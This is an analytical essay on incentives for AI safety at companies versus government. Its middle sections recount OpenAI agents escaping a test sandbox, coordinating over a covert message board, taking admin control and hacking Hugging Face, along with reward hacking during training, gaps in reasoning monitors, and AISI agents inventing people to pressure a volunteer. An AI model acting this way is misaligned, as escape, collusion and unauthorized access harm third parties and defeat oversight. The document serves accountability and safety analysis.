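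Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, presents the issue as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning is close to that of the race model. The company adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose.

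The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable AI system, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead disappears. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match their safety, and delay if necessary. Anthropic makes no such commitment for a close race against a careless competitor, where the model predicts the lowest safety. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

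Anthropic credits its original Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's release, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The revised policy adds regular public risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Even so, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that many now expect it to make only safety efforts that don't interfere much with its business.

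Anthropic's record fits the theory well, though one company's record can't show how every company would behave. The promise produced results while Anthropic could afford to keep it, and Anthropic withdrew it when it expected the cost to rise. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, the answer is a rule that binds every developer, which doesn't require the government to build models itself.

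### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The company had warned investors in its prospectus that its need for the best models might conflict with safety, and that capabilities could advance faster than it could develop safeguards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, warns that shareholder pressure could worsen this conflict.

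A long pause would also be expensive because revenue would fall while computing bills continued. Mills reports that Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing power and that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan. In his reading, the prospectus also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without self-improvement of this kind.

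However, Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little direct power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance investors' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, that generally elects a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors can't vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or attract staff. Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, enough to survive a moderate delay.

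This structure protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but it gives the public less protection from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and he doubts that the trust is really a safety body.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who writes on corporate governance, asks who could insist on a delay over the chief executive's objection. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year, a stake few investors could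 afford. Sharma recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, so that they know whether they can afford to use their own safeguards.

### The November 2026 statement

The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, weakening its safety pledges, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

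*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes signatories who include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the distrust doesn't seem confined to one faction. But they disagree about what a safe company would do, and a few, including a co-founder of xAI, have built AI businesses of their own. Their signatures provide no new evidence. Anthropic's own documents confirm the charge that it weakened its pledges, but whether the company is reckless depends on what its rivals would do if it stopped.

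Anthropic answers its critics by saying it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", as a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. The spread of scaling policies is evidence for this. But competitors that copy Anthropic's promises may also copy its decisions to withdraw them.

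Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes a related defense, that a careful company should join the race because it can do so more safely than the others. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he doesn't know whether that can justify building something that threatens everyone. But he insists that anyone who relies on this defense must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. By that standard, a company's political work matters as much as its research. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, Constantin reports, while Amodei has publicly asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments.

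### Lawsuits and investigations

Courts and regulators put pressure on companies. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system is perfect, and that policy should cover the whole industry. Florida had already sued in June, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits.

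Suits like these can be expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A similar payment would be about 2 percent of OpenAI's March valuation. The risk of paying that much is a strong reason to fix a product that harms teenagers, but a much weaker reason to give up a lead in a race that might decide the company's future.

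Most of the allegations concern harms that have already happened to identifiable people, which courts are good at handling. But some of the states also want judges to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, Xinhua reports. Such an order would take effect before any catastrophe and wouldn't depend on the company's ability to pay. No court has granted one, and consumer protection law may be a poor basis for it.

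The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. It demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the states sued, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

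The FTC's involvement could make reputation a more effective check on AI companies. Companies advertise their safety because customers, investors and recruits value it, but outsiders can't easily verify the claims, so a company may benefit from seeming safer than it is. The FTC is better placed to verify them because it can use its legal powers to read internal documents and question executives. But its concern is consumer protection, and a company could describe its safeguards honestly while still taking an enormous risk.

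### Staff and customers

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else outside management, and companies compete hard to hire them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, made headlines worldwide and later spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters, Nolan reports. Resignations draw attention to a problem, but they can also leave a company with fewer people who worry about it. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, but until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see them, according to its policy's change log.

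The incentives that customers give AI companies depend on who the customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares four markets: businesses, government agencies, consumers, and the AI developers themselves. Businesses and government agencies tend to avoid risk, so companies that sell to them have commercial reasons to provide the reliability and security that the country also needs. Consumers know less about what they are buying, and their use can harm other people. Developers may use their own models to improve their other products or speed up their research. CNAS warns that this internal use is hard to see from outside and creates risks of misuse and misalignment that governments will struggle to manage.

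CNAS also points out that security interests can conflict with one another. The United States wants models that are hard to misuse and behave as intended, but it also wants to stay ahead of China, which can encourage the same haste as commercial competition. Market structure presents a similar difficulty, because a single dominant company might become too big for the government to control, while many small ones would make it harder to limit access to dangerous models or agree on safety practices.

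Commercial incentives can make companies cautious even with their most capable models. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and a company with business customers and a reputation to protect had good reasons to do so. But before a model is released, consumers can't sue over it and customers can't reject it. Sitaraman and Pascal want public officials to be present during this period. CNAS recommends requiring companies to tell the government about severe misuse and misalignment risks, particularly those from internal use.

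## What happened when company staff met dangerous models first?

Three cases from 2026 test Sitaraman and Pascal's claim about company engineers. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because the model was so good at hacking. In June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) breached an Australian Medicare portal. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. None of these events threatened humanity, but in each case company staff were the first people in a position to learn what a model could do.

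In each case, the important details are who noticed the danger, how soon, whom they told and what they decided. An accident at a British government institute, also in July, lets readers compare company staff with public employees.

### Anthropic's Mythos

Of the three cases, Mythos reflects best on the companies. Anthropic's staff recognized the model's hacking ability before any general release, and the company contacted the government. Anthropic then limited access to organizations responsible for critical software. Those organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

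Control over access was the weak point. Reports later emerged that unauthorized people had used Mythos, and every organization that receives a model is another place where an outsider might get in. A government laboratory could have kept Mythos in a classified building, but then the people who maintain critical software couldn't have used it. Sharing it with them would have created a similar risk.

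The case is also a fairly easy test of a company's restraint. Anthropic gave up some sales for a while, but it could keep developing the model and learning from it. Under the race model, a company is least cautious when a precaution could make it lose its lead, but a company can hold back a finished AI model without falling behind.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents being tested were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exploited flaws in the software around them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

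A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and that only a small number of employees had been using, carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, had a smaller role. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

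The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server. Others reply, and the server becomes an improvised message board. | There is no sign that anyone noticed. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. | One internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access. |
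| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity on the research network. | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test and the message board. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
| 5 July | The server has crashed under the agents' activity. | Responders discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, then rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. | Security staff have blocked the flaws they know about. |
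| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. | Nobody responds. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Nobody responds. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | OpenAI doesn't know that its own agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems. | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
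| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence. | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably carried out the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. | |

Someone at OpenAI therefore saw the problem about six weeks before the break-in. The Next Web wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI "knew" in late May, but it is more accurate to say that one team knew. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told. The leaders who handled the server's collapse in July didn't know the message board existed, so they treated the collapse as an ordinary security problem. They repaired the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed two days after the shutdown.

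The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse. The responders had found the message board, and they knew that agents were using the server to move around the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to continue. Its two accounts of these weeks, published on the same day, also differ slightly in their judgment. In the technical report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post, says "should have".

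OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

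### Who alerted whom

Early accounts differed on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) put their first communication about the hack on or around 20 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) reconstructed events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference and listed an inquiry from OpenAI under 16 July. OpenAI's later technical report dates the inquiry to 17 July and describes it as a question from OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, about whether its own data was affected.

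The 17 July date is the best supported. Reuters' sources may have been counting only the conversation about OpenAI's responsibility, which took place on 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't identify them when asked.

On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions the report, and a source told Reuters that the FBI had received it.

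OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, but the company had little chance of keeping it secret, since the victim had already published an account of the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. The technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face and with JFrog, the maker of the compromised server software, but it doesn't mention OpenAI notifying any government agency.

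### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained each answer. Press coverage had generally described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The attack could not have improved their scores.

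METR's work provides good evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in late May and the response on 19 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behavior, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR therefore can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of who knew what, and most of the evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

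The findings about the agents have limits too. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed errors in this analysis and expects it missed others. It also can't rule out that the model misled it, although it saw no specific case of this.

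OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR says that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. It also acknowledges that it depends on companies' goodwill and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. This influenced some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

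OpenAI's own report doesn't include the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and this omission may matter.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian government waited much longer than Hugging Face for an explanation. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not know until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor.

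The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it. Better monitoring would fix slow detection, while slow reporting calls for a legal duty to report. Either way, for about three months the Australian government couldn't investigate the breach or look for similar intrusions elsewhere.

A government-owned American laboratory might have told an ally sooner, for diplomatic reasons. But it might have kept quiet to avoid an embarrassing dispute between governments, especially if the work was classified.

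### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI took more drastic steps from late July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model. In August, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the newest models it meant to release. Axios reported that the company was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra. When the technical report appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

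These pauses are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop. OpenAI describes them as costly, and Reuters reported that the company's executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing. But OpenAI paused only after the break-in had become public. Fifteen states had told it to preserve documents, and in the last week of August Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. The warnings in May and June, which only insiders knew about, led to no comparable pause. Public exposure, legal pressure and real alarm coincided, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

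OpenAI's new rules address several earlier mistakes. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The most serious alerts summon staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The company is also setting clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can halt a run and who can approve a restart. High-risk work may no longer have a direct or indirect connection to the internet.

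Despite these rules, OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now runs frontier training with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The review before staff use is important because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released.

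### A similar accident at a public institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, tests frontier models, often before the public can use them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

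In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's incident closely resembled OpenAI's accident. Both organizations had turned off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Both gave agents tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. At OpenAI, 198 of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, an error in the instructions led agents in some runs to believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. Neither organization was monitoring the tests for this kind of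 behavior, and both discovered it through general security tools.

The public employees were less careful in one respect. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents open access. This had been a reasonable risk with weaker models, and AISI concedes that it didn't reconsider the decision quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorized actions took place from 25 to 28 July. They began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed what its agents had done, so AISI's staff had a warning that OpenAI's staff did not.

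AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, while OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to begin stopping theirs. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then, compared with eight days between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and the alert that exposed it. But AISI's job was much easier because it had only 122 runs to check, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

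One accident at a small British testing body can't show how a large American government developer would behave. AISI wasn't working in the closed, classified facility that Sitaraman and Pascal imagine, where agents would presumably have no internet connection. Still, AISI is the closest available comparison, since it was doing the same kind of work in the same month with one of the same models, and the absence of a profit motive didn't prevent the accident.

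### Incentives, communication and novelty

The table gives the most likely cause of each failure. OpenAI has published little about its employees' reasons, so these are judgments.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Would public employees have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sighting in late May didn't reach security leaders | Poor internal communication | Probably not |
| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | Novelty, and no clear rule for stopping | Only with a stricter rule, which a company can also adopt |
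| Hacking tests resumed two days after the server's shutdown | Haste, perhaps commercial | Possibly, if they had more time |
| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during tests | Priorities, and perhaps cost | AISI had no purpose-built monitoring either |
| Training rewarded agents for cheating | An unsolved technical problem | No |
| Australia was told about the Medicare breach after three months | Unclear, though a wish to protect the company's reputation is possible | Uncertain |

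Poor communication explains the most important failure. OpenAI observes that this kind of behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. A team that studies model behavior might see a curious side effect of training, while a security team sees a faulty server, and neither recognizes that agents are cooperating to escape. Large public agencies are also divided into departments, and secrecy rules could make the problem worse by limiting what colleagues may tell one another.

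The newness of the situation is a good excuse for some of the rest. OpenAI believes this was the first time a group of AI agents had attacked anyone without authorization, so its responders had no earlier case to learn from. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable in so many ways that it's possible to lose track of any one ability (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). Newness is a much weaker excuse for the decision on 27 June, because staff had already seen the behavior by then.

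Commercial pressure is most plausible where safety would have required time or computing power. Monitoring every test uses computing power that could go to training or selling models, and a longer shutdown in July would have delayed research. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organization Palisade Research studies AI agents, told Reuters that the incident should make people question how much any leading company will spend on burdensome security while racing the others. He thinks companies won't make that investment without government oversight. That is a reasonable inference, but no published document shows an OpenAI employee choosing to continue because of a deadline or a competitor.

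The training problem has less to do with ownership. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards by exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and did so increasingly often during one training run. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI had also trained the main research model to be highly persistent. Businesses will pay for persistence, but a government would want it too.

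These events do support one part of Sitaraman and Pascal's argument. The first people who could have stopped the July attack were company employees, working with a model that hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known about. Letting officials test models shortly before release wouldn't have helped, since no release was planned. To intervene in time, officials would have needed access during training, or a rule requiring the team that saw the misbehavior in May to report it.

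### Cases that nobody has disclosed

Most of this evidence comes from organizations that investigated themselves and published the results. The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, since the victim discovered it. Axios reported that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reported that METR had already described 44 incidents in May in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, based on information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI chose to share.

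A company that never looks for such incidents will have none to report, so a short list may mean good safeguards or poor monitoring. Companies may also hide the most embarrassing cases and publicize those that make their products look powerful. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the developers' incidents were publicity stunts, though the damage to Hugging Face makes this unlikely for the July attack. Public bodies could be equally selective, and AISI was also reporting its own mistakes.

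The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to The Next Web, that duty begins when a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a research model like the one that led the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents then did.

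## Do elections and political appointees make officials careful?

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite an alert. Public officials who ran an AI laboratory would face similar choices. Sitaraman and Pascal expect officials to choose better, partly because of "political appointees managing risks to the president", the first route of accountability in their footnote 45. This route depends on voters being willing to punish a president for a disaster, and on several people passing that pressure down to the developers.

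### From voters to developers

| Link | Tools | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and the president | Re-election or defeat | Voters may not know about the danger, or may care more about other things |
| The president and the appointee | Appointment (with Senate confirmation for senior posts), instructions, dismissal | The president may value loyalty or speed above caution |
| The appointee and the program manager | Orders, budgets, reassignment | The appointee may not understand the work well enough to spot a problem |
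| The program manager and the developer | Rules for tests, assignments, the power to stop a run | The developer may not report what happened |

At a contractor-operated laboratory there is one more link, because the developers work for the contractor.

*Political Appointees and the Competence of Federal Program Management* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2006) describes how chains like this one fail. People at different levels may want different things, superiors may be unable to see what their subordinates are doing, or someone may be bad at the job. If each of the four links worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, pressure from voters would reach the developers only 41 percent of the time. Bad news also has to pass up the chain through people who may not want to report it.

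A president is least accountable to voters in a second term, because the Constitution forbids a third. Voters can still punish the president's party, and most presidents care about their legacy, but the president can no longer be voted out.

### Risks to the president

Risks to the president can differ from risks to the public. If a model nearly escapes from a government laboratory, the public is in danger even if nobody hears about it, while the president is in political danger mainly if the story gets out. An appointee could protect the president by fixing the problem or by keeping it secret, and secrecy may be easier. Caution can also be a political risk, since opponents may blame the president for falling behind China.

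Elections also give officials a reason to focus on near-term risk. Suppose a program carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance is about 18 percent over 20 years, but only 2 percent over the two years before the next election. An official who worried only about that election would ignore almost nine-tenths of the 20-year risk, but would face the drawbacks of a delay immediately.

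After human extinction, there would be no voters to remove officials and no courts to award damages. Elections can reduce the risk of extinction only if officials act on forecasts, or if voters punish smaller accidents and near misses severely enough to make officials careful in general. Both are difficult when voters judge by results. If a president approves a training run with a 1% chance of disaster, the run will probably go well and the president can take credit for the progress. Voters would need to learn that approving the run was reckless even though no disaster followed.

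### When elections encourage popular mistakes

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole built a simple model of how elections affect officials' decisions. An official makes one decision in each of two periods, with an election in between. Each decision has two options, and voters lean towards one of them. The popular option is right with probability *p*. The official knows which option is right, but shares the public's interests only with probability *π*.

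Suppose an official must decide whether to continue a government AI project or pause it for safety work. Continuing is popular, and is the right choice 60 percent of the time (*p* = 0.6). The official has an 80 percent chance of sharing the public's interests (*π* = 0.8). Voters don't find out before the election whether the first decision was right.

An official whom voters can't remove (a "judge" in Maskin and Tirole's terms) follows their own judgment and is right 80 percent of the time. A politician who badly wants to stay in office continues the project even when they know it should pause, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. The politician's first decision is therefore right only 60 percent of the time. Voters can't tell from that decision whether the politician is good or bad, because both kinds behave identically. After the election the politician has no reason to pander, so the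 second decision is right 80 percent of the time.

| Who decides | Chance the first decision is right | Chance the second is right | Expected number of right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| A politician who badly wants to stay in office | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| An official whom voters can't remove | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| A politician who cares more about the decision | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.63 |

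The politician in the last row does slightly better than the judge because elections help remove officials who don't share the public's interests. Such officials are more likely to make the unpopular choice, so voters gain a little by replacing anyone who makes it.

Whether politicians pander depends on how much they value office. Let *G* be the satisfaction of making the decision they prefer, *R* the value of holding office for its own sake, and *β* the weight they give to the future. They pander when

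*β*(*G* + *R*) / *G* > 1.

If *G* and *R* are both 1 and *β* is 0.8, the left side is 1.6, so the politician panders. But if today's decision matters ten times as much to the politician as an ordinary one, the left side falls to 0.8 × 2 / 10 = 0.16, and the politician does what they think is right. Maskin and Tirole conclude that politicians are better suited than judges to making very important decisions, such as whether to go to war.

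They reach the opposite conclusion about highly technical decisions. When the right option takes effort to find, a politician who may lose office for choosing it has less reason to look. Stopping a dangerous training run is both momentous and technical, so it's unclear from the model who should decide. The answer may depend largely on how the danger first appears. A president would probably treat a clear warning of extinction as momentous, but the first sign at OpenAI was some odd messages on a server.

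Pandering is also less of a problem when voters see results early. Maskin and Tirole find that even a politician who badly wants to stay in office makes the right first decision if voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether it was right. Publicizing near misses would therefore improve decisions as well as punish bad ones.

Maskin and Tirole model elected officials and deliberately leave out appointees who answer to a superior. An appointee whom the president can dismiss probably shares the president's worries about elections. But the appointee has to satisfy only the president, who, unlike voters, can read classified reports. That should reduce pandering, provided the president wants to hear about problems and not just good news.

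### What voters reward

Natural disasters offer a way to test whether voters reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal spending on disaster relief with spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year and each county's vote in the previous election.

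Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but found no clear reward for preparedness. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, and they estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Their estimate for preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any reward within the margin of error would be far smaller than the reward for relief.

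A dollar spent on preparedness nonetheless prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The long-run figure depends on assumptions about interest rates and how quickly flood defenses wear out. Both figures are averages, so the next project might prevent less damage. Despite these returns, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and less than $200 million a year on preparedness.

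Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters don't reward spending on preparedness. Voters didn't reward it even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is unlikely to be the main reason. They also didn't reward large projects more than small ones. The form of the spending mattered more, because voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no measurable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Safety work on an AI model, such as delaying a training run, is also a collective benefit that pays individuals nothing directly.

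Voters didn't clearly punish the president's party for disasters either. Counties with more damage were not significantly less likely to support the party, although the estimated penalty roughly doubled for damage in the year before an election. A president can't prevent a hurricane, so this is weak evidence about how voters would react to an accident at a government laboratory. They might be much angrier about a disaster that officials had caused.

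Other research is more optimistic about voters. In 2022, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters are more interested in preparedness than earlier work suggested and that legislators underestimate this interest, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. This can be consistent with the earlier work, because people may support prevention when asked about it but still vote on other issues.

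WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino on why some voters oppose spending on disaster preparedness. The main reason seems to be that these voters are poorly informed about its benefits, not that they lack personal experience with disasters. If so, officials could win support for AI safety by explaining what it prevents, which would be harder if the program were classified.

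### Program ratings under appointees and career managers

Even if voters did want prevention, appointees would have to be able to deliver it. Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office rated hundreds of federal programs from 0 to 100, which created an unusual opportunity to compare appointees with career managers. The ratings used about 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions on each program's purpose, planning, management and results, and results made up half the score.

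Gilmour and Lewis analyzed the first 234 programs to receive ratings. Programs in bureaus led by Senate-confirmed appointees scored about 10 points lower than those in bureaus led by members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of senior managers, after adjusting for program type, department and the politics when the program began. The gaps were largest in planning and results, at about 15 points each, and there was no significant difference in clarity of purpose.

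*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) repeated the comparison using data on 614 programs and the people who ran them. The ratings gap between programs run by political appointees and those run by career managers was smaller, at 5 to 6 points, which is enough to move a program from the 90th percentile to the 95th, or from the 5th to the 10th. Career managers had been in their jobs for an average of 38 months, and 71 percent had worked in the bureau before. For Senate-confirmed appointees, the figures were 20 months and 25 percent. Longer tenure and previous work in the bureau were associated with better ratings. Appointees had slightly more education and much more experience managing private organizations, but neither was associated with better ratings.

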